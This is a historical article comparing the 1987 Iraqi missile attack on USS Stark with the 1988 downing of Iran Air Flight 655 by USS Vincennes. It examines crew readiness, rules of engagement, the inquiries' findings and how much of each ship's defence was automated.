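# USS Stark, USS Sides and the Vincennes shootdown: crew readiness and automation in naval air defence

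## Warships, defences and rules of engagement in the Persian Gulf, 1987–1988

Twice in the last years of the Iran–Iraq War (1980–1988), American naval crews had a few minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft meant to attack. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark. Both hit, 37 sailors died, and the ship never fired a weapon. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at what its crew thought was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people aboard died. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes that morning, also had the airliner on its radar, and its captain judged that it was not a threat.

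Stark's crew failed to act against a real attack (a miss), while the crew of Vincennes shot down a harmless airliner (a false alarm). Much of the argument about these ships is about whether a navy can make one of these errors rarer without making the other more common.

### Why the warships were there

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the American military inquiry into the loss of the airliner, found that Iraq bought Exocets from France in 1983 and began hitting ships in 1984, hoping to cut Iran's oil revenue and so end the war on land. Iran responded by attacking tankers. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, counted 187 attacks on shipping by Iran's air force and warships from March 1984 onward, most of them before August 1986. After that, Iran rarely risked its fighters and relied more on the Revolutionary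 Guard's small boats, whose crews used rockets and small arms. It also laid mines.

Iraq continued to use aircraft. It flew 330 anti-shipping missions in the nine months before the attack on Stark and struck 40 ships, according to an article in the May 1988 issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. Iraqi aircraft were therefore the most likely to hit a ship in the Gulf in May 1987, although the same article describes Iraq as practically an American ally. Iran had declared part of the central Gulf off limits to foreign ships, and Iraq regarded any ship inside that zone as hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), but Stark was outside the zone.

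In the spring of 1987, the United States committed to escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had been re-registered under the American flag. Kuwait, like other Gulf states, backed Iraq, and Iran saw the escorts as a provocation. A mine damaged the escorted tanker Bridgeton in July 1987, and another damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988. The United States retaliated on 18 April by attacking Iranian oil platforms, and sank or crippled two Iranian frigates and a missile boat in the fighting that day. The Navy then extended its protection to all friendly neutral shipping, according to ADST, an American diplomatic oral-history archive.

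Iran had also built launch sites near the Strait of Hormuz for the Silkworm, a heavy anti-ship missile fired from land. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said this missile was the reason for sending a ship like Vincennes into such confined waters.

### Two frigates and a cruiser

Stark and Sides were Oliver Hazard Perry-class frigates, escorts with crews of roughly 200. Vincennes carried nearly twice as many people. The report of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry into the attack on Stark, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under a freedom-of-information request, describes the equipment on a frigate of this class. The main air-search radar gave a contact's distance and direction but not its height. A separate fire-control system, the Mk 92, had two radars, each able to track one aircraft closely enough to aim a weapon. The ship had Standard SM-1 anti-aircraft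 missiles, a 76 mm gun, heavy machine guns, decoy launchers and one Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-second defence against missiles.

Vincennes had Aegis, which joins a radar, computers and missiles in one system. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can track more than 100 targets at once. The radar measures height as well as distance and bearing. The cruiser fired the newer SM-2 missile and had two 5-inch guns and two Phalanx mounts, one of which was out of order on the day of the shootdown.

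Although the cruiser was far more capable on paper, two of its advantages helped it little on 3 July. Aegis gives a crew more time by detecting aircraft at long range, but Flight 655 took off from an airfield only 47 nautical miles away and was in the air for about seven minutes. Aegis also could not tell what kind of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so.

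### The combat information centre

A modern warship fights from its combat information centre (CIC), the room where the crew gathers sensor data and controls the weapons. The crew there follows events outside the ship through symbols on screens and reports over headsets. The captain is responsible for everything the ship does, but when the captain is elsewhere, the tactical action officer (TAO) on watch may direct its weapons.

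On Stark that night the TAO was a lieutenant. One ensign was both the CIC watch officer and the weapons control officer, the person who works the console used to assign the ship's weapons. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct the TAO in an emergency, or to take over. Enlisted specialists watched the radars, listened for enemy emissions and operated the fire-control equipment. The ship was in Condition III, in which about a third of the crew stands watch at battle stations. General quarters, the call that sends everyone to battle stations, came only after the first missile hit.

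Vincennes had been at general quarters for more than half an hour before the airliner took off, with Captain Will Rogers in the CIC. His standing orders allowed only himself and the TAO to release weapons. For the Gulf he had reorganised the CIC so that the TAO ran the fight against surface craft while another senior officer, call sign "Golf Whiskey", followed the air picture and advised Rogers on it. An air defence coordinator, a supervisor who tried to identify each contact, and an operator who passed track information over a voice circuit worked under Golf Whiskey. Rogers learned about the aircraft largely by word of mouth through this chain. He sought and got consent to fire from his superior on a flagship at Bahrain, though the rules let a captain fire without asking if there was no time.

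### Layers of defence, from the outside in

An Exocet has a nominal range of 38 nautical miles and flies just below the speed of sound, or about ten miles a minute. A ship therefore uses its outer defences against the aircraft before it launches the missile, and its inner defences against the missile.

A ship's outermost defence is the radio. The crew calls the contact on the military and civil distress frequencies, gives the contact's position relative to the ship, and asks who it is and what it intends. If the reply is missing or unsatisfactory, the crew tells it to turn away or face defensive measures. But Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, and that each ship had only one radio for the civil band. In the month before the shootdown, American ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to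 airliners. A crew with that experience would have had some reason to think that any contact it challenged was military.

Next, the ship locks its fire-control radar onto one target, holding a narrow beam on it. The lock prepares a shot and also serves as a threat, since a fighter's warning receiver alerts the pilot. Airliners do not normally carry such receivers, so a lock that would alarm an Iraqi fighter pilot gave the crew of Flight 655 no warning.

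If warnings fail, a ship can fire missiles. An SM-2 homes on radar energy reflected from the target, so the ship has to illuminate the target during the missile's final approach, as Defense Industry Daily's *Serious Dollars for AEGIS Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* explains. A captain who waits too long loses room for a second shot. Crowe judged that Rogers, on Vincennes, had to act when the aircraft was not much less than ten miles away. The U.S. Naval Institute judged that Stark could have used its older Standard missiles against the Iraqi aircraft but not against the Exocets. At shorter range, a ship can also use its main gun, which is 76 mm on the frigates and 5-inch on the cruiser.

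Chaff launchers throw up a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, which an incoming missile's radar may mistake for the ship. On Stark, someone had to leave the CIC and go out on deck to arm the launchers, which took about 45 seconds. Once armed, they could produce a full cloud in only a few more seconds.

The Phalanx gun was the last line of defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* gave its rate of fire as 3,000 rounds a minute and its range as about one mile, which an Exocet covers in some six seconds. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun opens fire at 4,000 yards in automatic mode, which would double the time, though that figure may be for a later version. Either way, the crew would have almost no time to confer. A frigate had one mount, which could not fire through the ship's own structure, so the crew might have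 to turn the ship before the gun could fire at a missile.

### What Phalanx and Aegis do by themselves

Phalanx has its own radar and computer, and what it does with them depends on a setting that the crew chooses.

In standby, the equipment has power and warms up, but the gun will not engage anything until someone selects another setting. A Commander Urban said in a May 1987 press report, held in the newspaper archive Papers Past, that the system could fire its first shot in five seconds if it was already energised, but needed five to six minutes if it was cold.

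In manual mode, Phalanx searches for and tracks contacts, assesses whether they are threats and recommends firing, but a person must fire the gun. An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* expected the system to sound alarms in this mode.

The U.S. Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000) sets out the gun system's two operating modes. In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole sequence, from search to checking that it has destroyed the target. The operator can only override the gun and make it disengage.

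Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He preferred to risk a miss rather than a false alarm, which was understandable when Iraqi aircraft passed American ships daily. But Sharp found that on the night of the attack Phalanx remained in standby throughout and was never even switched to manual.

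People who study automated weapons say a human is "in the loop" when the system waits for a person's command, as Phalanx does in manual mode, and "on the loop" when the system can act by itself while a person supervises and may stop it, as in automatic mode. Settings on real ships can fall somewhat between the two. The working Phalanx mount on Vincennes was in automatic with "hold fire" on, which, judging by its name, should have kept it from shooting until someone lifted the hold.

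*Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes Aegis as the first system in the Navy capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air attack. Operators control how much it does automatically through "doctrine statements" rather than a single switch. These are rules, entered beforehand, that set what the computer does when a contact meets certain conditions. The military specification for ships' combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. Broadly, in manual operation people take each step between detecting a contact and firing at it. In semi-automatic operation the computers prepare the engagement and a person orders the shot. In automatic operation the system may launch against whatever fits the rules, so the most important human judgement is made when the rules are written.

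On 3 July the rules in force on Vincennes included one that queried the identity of nearby contacts every minute and one that labelled unidentified aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more "assumed enemy". Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, well below that threshold. The missiles launched only after Rogers had turned a firing key, so a human was in the loop.

### Telling an attacker from a passer-by

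Identification, friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. The airliner answered in Mode III from take-off until the missiles reached it. IFF is much better at confirming friends than at finding foes, because an American aircraft can prove it is friendly with a further military mode, while an attacker can switch its transponder off. A Mode III answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and had at times flown along the civil air routes.

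Electronic support measures (ESM) are receivers that detect and classify another craft's radar. They can reveal that a fighter has locked its radar onto the ship, as the Iraqi aircraft did with Stark. Vincennes picked up no radar from Flight 655, which was some evidence against an attack and part of the reason Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. But Iran also had television-guided Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, which a pilot could fire by sight, without using radar.

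Because identification was so uncertain, the rules of engagement (ROE), the orders governing when a commander may warn, threaten or fire, relied heavily on an aircraft's behaviour. A captain had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown "hostile intent", which was a matter of judgement. If a potentially hostile contact kept closing after a warning and the captain believed an attack was imminent, he had the right and the duty to defend the ship. The ROE listed further steps between the first radio call and that point, such as locking on with radar, turning to bring weapons to bear, and firing flares and warning shots.

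Stark and Vincennes sailed under the same basic order, which included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." After the attack on Stark, commanders clarified the rules, stressing that a captain need not wait to be shot at. A 1986 supplement had already described the gravest danger as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to behave normally until the end. Taken literally, this meant that normal behaviour was poor evidence that a craft was harmless. By July 1988, local guidance also required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy" until they had evidence otherwise. General George Crist, the regional commander, moved to correct this guidance after the shootdown.

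The table sets the three ships side by side.

| Ship | Date | Threat | What it fired | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | 17 May 1987 | Iraqi Mirage F1 with two Exocets | Nothing | TAO; captain away from the CIC | Two hits, 37 dead |
| Vincennes | 3 July 1988 | Airliner that the crew took for an F-14, during a gun battle with Iranian boats | Two SM-2 missiles at the airliner | Captain, with a superior's consent | About 290 dead |
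| Sides | 3 July 1988 | The same airliner | Nothing | Captain | Correct judgement; no effect on the outcome |

There are four competing explanations for the two incidents. Sharp attributed the loss on Stark to poor readiness, and the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted his conclusion that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it before the first hit. Others attribute the Vincennes shootdown to command judgement, because the captain of Sides watched the same airliner as Rogers and saw no reason to shoot. Another explanation is that displays and circumstances misled a competent crew on Vincennes, which had a few minutes to piece together scattered and partly wrong information while fighting another battle. Those who attribute the loss on Stark to a lack of automatic defence argue that its Phalanx should already have been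 set to fire without waiting for anyone in the CIC to recognise the attack.

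## USS Stark and the view that an unready crew was the cause

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reached Bahrain three days after the attack and held hearings there until 5 June 1987. He concluded that Stark's crew had enough warning to defend the ship, weapons capable of defending it, and rules of engagement that allowed them to. On this view, Stark took two hits without defending itself because the watch was not ready to fight, and the captain had let it become unready.

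The U.S. Navy Office of the Judge Advocate General (2018) released Sharp's report with most of his opinions blacked out, so his reasoning is available mainly in his findings of fact, a short executive summary and the sentences that journalists quoted from a censored version in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* quotes the harshest of these sentences, in which Sharp wrote that Captain Glenn Brindel "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and let the ship's readiness for air attack disintegrate until the team in the CIC could not defend it.

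Congressional staff were in Bahrain at the same time, for about three days. On their lawyers' advice, the officers under investigation made no statements to them, except for a written one from Brindel, so the staff interviewed only enlisted sailors. They produced the House Armed Services Committee's 30-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Promising Career Goes Down in Flames* (1987), the staff faulted the crew for waiting too long to radio the pilot and for not turning the ship so that Phalanx could fire. The U.S. Naval Institute considered Sharp's inquiry more authoritative because he could cross-examine everyone. The staff's agreement with Sharp supports his findings only a little, since both teams questioned the same crew about the same few minutes.

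### From the first warning to the second hit

The times below are mostly from Sharp, who compiled them from testimony and from radio traffic recorded by another frigate. He had to move some of the recorded times forward by a minute to make them fit. Rear Admiral David Rogers, who led a joint inquiry with Iraqi officials in Baghdad, gave times about an hour later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says*, which looks like a time zone difference. Other accounts put the first hit at 2112 rather than 2109. The order of events is fairly certain, but intervals of a minute or two are unreliable.

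At about 2000, an American AWACS (airborne warning and control system) radar aircraft warned Stark of an Iraqi fighter roughly 200 nautical miles away. The warning came over a data link through the destroyer USS Coontz, which was in port in Bahrain. At about 2015, Brindel stopped in the CIC and told the TAO, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the fighter closely. He also reminded Moncrief that Iraqi pilots had lately been flying further south. By 2031 Brindel was on the bridge, and the ship was making a full-power run to test its engines.

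The crew of Coontz kept reporting the aircraft's position and described it as flying a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots flew against shipping. At 2055 Brindel asked why Stark's radar did not show it. An operator in the CIC reached over a colleague's shoulder and switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting, and at about 2058 the aircraft appeared, 70 miles out. Brindel had left the bridge for his cabin by then, and nobody told him that the radar had picked it up.

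At about 2102, the radar operator told Moncrief that the aircraft would come within four miles of the ship if it held its course. A minute later, with the aircraft 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." Around 2104, the staff of the Middle East Force, the command to which Stark belonged, asked whether the ship was tracking the aircraft. Stark's crew replied that it was, and that they judged the aircraft to be an Iraqi F-1, a Mirage fighter.

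At about 2105 the aircraft turned towards Stark from 32.5 miles away, on a course that would take it almost directly overhead. A contact on such a course stays on nearly the same bearing while its range shrinks, which is how sailors recognise that it is coming straight at them. Sharp found that nobody in the CIC noticed the turn.

The pilot fired his first Exocet at about 2107 from 22.5 miles. At ten miles a minute, the missile would take a little over two minutes to arrive. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and reported it, but the crew at first took it for a surface contact. In the same minute, Moncrief saw on radar that the aircraft had turned. He had an ensign call the captain, Brindel, who did not answer in his cabin and was not on the bridge. Brindel later said he had gone to the bathroom. Moncrief also told the radar operator to challenge the aircraft.

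The challenge went out at about 2108, as the pilot was firing his second missile from 15.5 miles. The operator gave the ship's bearing and distance from the aircraft and asked the pilot to identify himself. The rules also required him to address the aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, and to ask the pilot's intentions. In a second call, 37 seconds later by Rogers's reckoning, the operator asked about intentions but again left out the course, speed and altitude, the details that let a pilot recognise that a call is meant for him.

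At about 2109 the lookout called "missile inbound" over a sound-powered telephone. The call reached the bridge and a sailor wearing a headset in the CIC, but not Moncrief, who was also in the CIC. A technician locked a fire-control radar onto the aircraft, now about ten miles away. An officer began telling the Middle East Force by radio that a radar had locked onto Stark twice, but broke off mid-message. The first Exocet hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later, at about the time Brindel reached the CIC.

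The first missile did not explode, but Sharp judged it the more damaging of the two because it carried its burning fuel deeper into the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute attributed the casualties to the second missile. The crew did not turn the ship after the aircraft appeared on radar, and no officer ordered anyone to assign a weapon to the target.

Accounts differ on how much warning the aircraft's radar gave. The U.S. Naval Institute wrote that the fighter's radar locked onto Stark for several seconds at 2102, seven minutes before the first hit. Rogers reported that the crew first noticed the radar when the aircraft was 27 miles away and judged that the pilot was only searching. In his account, the lock came in the last minute or so. If the Naval Institute is right, Moncrief refused the radio warning just after a strong sign of danger, whereas Rogers's account gives him much less reason for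 alarm at that point. In either version, the unnoticed turn and the late challenge count against the watch.

### The gaps in the watch

Sharp's findings show how badly the CIC was organised for a fight, even though the ship was at a readiness condition that required sailors at its weapons and sensors:

- The weapons control console was empty. Moncrief sent the ensign to it at 2107, but the executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, was sitting in the chair. The ensign had to ask him to get up, and then begin starting the console.
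- The technician who operated Phalanx and one of the fire-control radars had left at about 2050 to use the toilet. A senior technician gave him permission, but neither of them told Moncrief. At 2104 the senior technician sent a sailor to look for him, and he had not returned when the missiles hit.
- Brindel believed that the ship was in "Condition III Yellow". Moncrief, the ensign and the radar operator all believed that it was in "Condition III White", a lower state of readiness in which the ensign did not need to have the weapons console running.
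- Gajan had come in at about 2104 to discuss administrative business. He saw that Moncrief was busy and waited by the chart table. He could have taken over, but never asked what was happening.
- The sailor at the ESM console had turned off the audible alarm for incoming missiles. He said later that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

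The misunderstanding over White and Yellow seems the most serious of these. The captain and the officer fighting the ship for him had different ideas of how ready it was supposed to be, whereas a man may be away from his post for 15 minutes even on a well-run ship. Brindel may have gone to his cabin believing that the watch was more alert than it was.

The silenced alarm probably mattered less than it sounds. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times soon after the attack thought an Exocet's homing radar might switch on only in the last seconds of flight, which would have left the crew almost no time to react to an alarm.

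Two accounts differ from Sharp's, in which Phalanx was in standby throughout. The Los Angeles Times reported Brindel as saying that he was keeping it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic. The U.S. Naval Institute described the crew as putting it into standby only at about 2108. Sharp's version deserves more weight because he had the watch's testimony and called on technical experts to establish what mode each system was in, whereas Brindel was not in the CIC. Sharp's version also makes the crew look worse, since a Phalanx in manual mode would at least have been searching for missiles.

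Stark's crew was generally competent. Under Brindel, the ship had won eight of nine excellence awards in its area and commendations in fleet exercises. Moncrief and the ensign held written qualifications for their posts. The crew was also very well prepared for fire. Each repair locker (the stations from which sailors fight fires and flooding) had 24 fully qualified men where the ship's manning document asked for 18 or 19, and the ship carried 34 sets of breathing apparatus against an allowance of 18. The crew never fired a weapon in the attack, but it then saved the burning, listing ship. So Sharp's case has to be limited to the CIC watch and its readiness for an air attack that evening.

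### Why the watch expected a harmless pass

The watch knew about the aircraft and had its nationality right. By Sharp's account, their mistake was to assume that it would fly by without doing anything, no closer than 11 miles, and they organised themselves to collect data for the report that ships had to file after warning an aircraft. The 11 miles do not match the four that the radar operator gave Moncrief at 2102, and may have come from an earlier course. Both distances were well within the missile's nominal range of 38 miles, and the pilot fired his first shot from about 22 miles away.

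They had reasons for this. Iraq had flown 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months, more than one a day, and none had ended in an attack on an American warship. An officer who treated each flight as an attack would have been wrong hundreds of times. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships daily, and that AWACS operators called the aircraft "strike support general" rather than "hostile".

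But Iraqi pilots hit 40 ships in those 330 missions, or about one for every eight missions, so a pilot on a ship attack profile was quite likely to fire at something. The record suggested that he would not fire at an American ship, but that was reassuring only if he could tell which ships were American.

The number of uneventful flights was also too small to rule out a rare disaster. A common rule of thumb in statistics is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 330 missions that is just under 1 per cent, which at Iraq's pace of flying would mean an attack on an American ship about every three months. Many of the missions probably went nowhere near an American ship, so the number of real trials was smaller and the true risk could have been even higher.

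The Iraqis' later account of the pilot fits an attack of this kind. His superiors told Rogers's team that he relied on radar alone, and apparently he never saw Stark in the dark. They said he learned only the next day that his target was American. He also believed that it was inside the zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping. Rogers put the ship 10 to 15 miles outside the zone and Sharp 20 miles outside, while the Iraqis put it 20 to 25 miles further east, inside the zone. Rogers's team did not interview the pilot, and Iraq had an interest in calling the attack a mistake. Still, no one has offered a convincing motive for a deliberate attack on a country that was helping Iraq's side.

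The type of aircraft is also in dispute. Sharp called it a Mirage F1, but listed whether a Mirage could carry two Exocets as a question for outside experts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* for Rogers's group described the attacker only as "believed to be" Mirage. According to MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a post on a commercial aviation site and so not a strong source, Iraq's version of the Mirage could carry only one Exocet, but two hit the ship. The suggested alternative is a Falcon 50 business jet that Iraq had fitted with a Mirage's radar and a missile mount under each wing. Cooper, in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate*, also argues that it was not a Mirage. The dispute makes little difference to the case against the crew, because they had correctly concluded that an Iraqi aircraft able to fire Exocets was approaching.

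### The briefings, the rules and USS Coontz

Stark's officers had heard about this danger several times. At a briefing in Djibouti on 28 February, staff of the Middle East Force told them that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. They also explained how to recognise the Iraqi ship attack profile. In a message on 14 May, the force reported such a flight in the central Gulf and said it expected more over the next two weeks. Another message, on 16 May, discussed flights on the 13th and 14th and again stressed the danger of indiscriminate attack. That day, Brindel attended an intelligence briefing about those flights. Iraqi pilots flew two more such flights on the morning of 17 May.

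The crew also had a remedy under the rules in force, which required a ship to tell unknown aircraft its identity and position. The briefers explained that this was meant to reduce the chance of an indiscriminate attack. The crew was to repeat its first call until it got a satisfactory answer or a warning became appropriate. A warning was appropriate if the aircraft kept closing without answering, identified itself but left its intentions unclear, or manoeuvred threateningly after a friendly reply. If radio calls failed, captains were instructed, "Do not stop after just one step". Any force they used had to be necessary and proportional.

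"No, wait" therefore matters a great deal to Sharp's case. The radar operator was asking Moncrief to let him make the call that the rules prescribed for a pilot who might not know what he was aiming at, not to shoot at a friendly aircraft. Waiting until 2108 took about five minutes, longer than the time between the aircraft's turn and the first hit.

It is less certain that an earlier call would have worked. The pilot's superiors said that he understood English and was monitoring the channels on which Stark's crew made its two calls, but heard neither. A radar lock might have worked better. The U.S. Naval Institute argued that the pilot could not have ignored one, but Stark's reports indicated that the crew had not locked onto any aircraft since joining the force.

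The best evidence that another crew might have acted differently comes from Coontz. On 14 May, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer. The crew asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a Standard missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The House staff held this up as the proper response. (The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* dated the encounter several weeks before the attack rather than three days. The flights that Sharp listed for 13 and 14 May make three days more likely.)

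The Coontz encounter shows that a crew in the same force, in the same week, could treat an Iraqi aircraft as a possible attacker without shooting it down. It does not show that the crew would have defeated an attack, because the pilot never turned towards the ship. Stark came close to doing something similar, since its radar operator asked to send the warning at 43 miles, earlier than the crew of Coontz sent theirs. It is unclear which ship was typical, because Iraqi aircraft passed American ships every day and one well-handled encounter does not show how most American crews reacted.

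### Higher command and faulty equipment

Some people defended the crew from the start. Summers (1987), in *Stark Tragedy*, complained of "innuendoes" against the captain and his men and blamed American policy. The Navy's story also changed. Within two days of the attack, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the ship had challenged the aircraft and that the attack came immediately afterward. A week later he called it a "sneak attack". News reports from June 1987 that Time reprinted contrasted this with the finding that two nearby American ships had told Stark the aircraft was bearing down on it.

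The U.S. Naval Institute made the most careful argument against leaving the blame with the crew. It accepted that Brindel had the authority to defend his ship, but said that having authority is not the same as being expected to use it. Before 17 May, the commander of the Middle East Force worried above all about mines and "political incidents", and shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft would have been a very serious one. On this account, Stark's watch was relaxed because its crew, new to the Gulf, had picked up the relaxed outlook of the whole force, whose crews believed that AWACS had the air picture covered.

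The same article compares Stark with the American defeat at Savo Island in August 1942. Eight months after the United States entered the war, a picket destroyer there missed a Japanese cruiser force passing within 10,000 yards. If crews could be that unprepared in wartime, it is harder to treat the mood in Stark's CIC as peculiar to one captain.

Brindel told a San Diego newspaper that the investigation "didn't go high enough", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*. He has a point about its scope. General George Crist, the regional commander, appointed Sharp and was the first to review his report. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the chief of naval operations, wrote in his review that the report was "correctly" focused on Stark, and that the Navy was separately examining larger questions about the chain of command. This arrangement made the inquiry much more likely to find fault in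 the CIC than at headquarters.

Brindel also objected to the full-power run. Atlantic Fleet ships such as Stark could do engineering training in the Gulf, while Pacific Fleet ships could not, and he said the crew's attention had been "less than what you would want". But the run had finished by about 2057, before the refused warning and the unnoticed turn. The run may help to explain why Brindel was on the bridge earlier in the evening, though it explains little of what happened in the CIC after he left.

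The argument about restraint is a good explanation of why nobody fired at the aircraft early, but it is much weaker on the steps short of firing. Calling the pilot, turning the ship and filling the empty posts carried little political risk, and Coontz's crew had taken most of these steps under the same commander. Headquarters staff had also sent two warnings about the danger that week, and they asked about this aircraft at 2058 and again around 2104.

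Brindel also blamed the equipment. In a letter to two military newspapers he admitted "deficiencies in the watch", but denied that they were the main cause and said that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Some evidence supports this. In Navy trials off Puerto Rico on 14 May, the ships' sensors at times lost track of simulated Exocets, and one of the ships was of Stark's class. Stark's equipment for automatically detecting and tracking radar contacts was also out of order, and Phalanx had an intermittent fault.

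These problems could explain why the crew did not detect the missiles, but not the earlier failures, because the crew tracked the aircraft continuously from about 2101 until the first hit and its turn was visible on the radar. Brindel was also responsible for some of the problems, since he had not filed the report notifying the Navy that the tracking equipment was broken.

### Punishment without a trial

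Trost relieved Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan on 19 June. Sharp had recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, chose an "admiral's mast", a hearing at which an admiral can impose punishment without a trial. Both men acknowledged in writing that they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection, and Kelso gave each a letter of reprimand, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported. Brindel asked to retire. He had been a captain only since January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won’t Be Court-Martialed*, so he had to leave at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in pension over his lifetime. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, with no pension. Gajan received a milder letter of admonition from another admiral and could stay in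 the Navy.

There was no trial, so no court weighed Sharp's account against Brindel's claims about the radar or his superiors. The two officers' acceptance of responsibility does not establish the cause either, since a captain is accountable for his ship's failures whatever their cause.

Kelso published his reasons for leniency, which was unusual. He cited the officers' heroism in saving the ship, and the distress that a long trial would cause the crew and the families of the dead. He also said that the attack was "unexpected" and came from a country that the Navy had not thought likely to be hostile to an American ship. Kelso counted that expectation in the officers' favour, although Sharp had treated it as one of the watch's faults.

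## USS Vincennes and the view that displays and circumstances misled the crew

When the missiles hit Stark, its captain was just reaching the CIC, where important posts were empty. On Vincennes, the captain and crew were all at battle stations, and the radar tracked the airliner accurately throughout. An unready watch, at least in Sharp's sense, therefore does not explain the shootdown. Fogarty concluded that the ship's computers held correct data but that Captain Will Rogers, who was busy fighting gunboats, received wrong reports. The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's work accepted this but disagreed about how much the wrong reports had mattered.

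### From take-off to the missile hits

Fogarty gave all times in Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind the clocks in Bandar Abbas. Many come from the ship's data tapes and are exact to the second. He estimated some of the others, so events within the same minute may be out of order.

Early that morning the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery reported 13 small Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. Vincennes went north to investigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At about 0615 the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. Vincennes and Montgomery closed in at high speed. When some of the boats turned towards the ships, Rogers asked for permission to fire. His superior in Bahrain, Rear Admiral A. A. Less, first had him confirm that the boats were not leaving. The shooting began at about 0643, and Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

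Flight 655 took off at 0647. The radar on Vincennes picked it up at 47 nautical miles and 900 feet, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as local orders required. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console. Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, writes that the crew missed a clear listing for the flight. The flight was 27 minutes late, which may have made it harder to match to the timetable.

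The crew began radio warnings at 0649. At about 0650 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" next to the aircraft's symbol on the large display. In the same minute a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The TAO ordered full rudder at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. The ship heeled sharply, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the CIC.

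At 0651, with the aircraft 28 miles away, Rogers's air-defence adviser, "Golf Whiskey", sent word to Bahrain that Vincennes would fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but said the ship must warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link, so he could not check the identification himself. Around this time, an officer in the CIC jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

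Golf Whiskey asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Rogers held off and ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar. The warnings continued without reply. The crew of Sides sent the last one on the civil distress frequency when the aircraft was about 15.5 miles from Vincennes. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. The first missile left 17 seconds later and hit at 0654:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet.

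Rogers made the decision to fire, and Aegis neither started the engagement nor sped it up. Other people had to act before the missiles could launch. The air defence coordinator had to select a weapon, and the missile console operator had to assign a radar to guide it. In the last minute before Rogers turned the firing key, the coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons, and each time the computer displayed a message to select a weapon. The missile operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times without getting the authorisation he needed. The coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

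### What the tapes recorded

Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the data from the ship's tapes, and the head of their team told Fogarty that the data was as good as any they had worked with. The radar had measured a steady climb to 13,500 feet. Altitude data from the airliner's transponder showed a climb to 12,900 feet three seconds before the first hit. The only IFF response recorded for the aircraft was Mode III, code 6760. Witnesses from Sides also remembered a climbing aircraft with a Mode III response.

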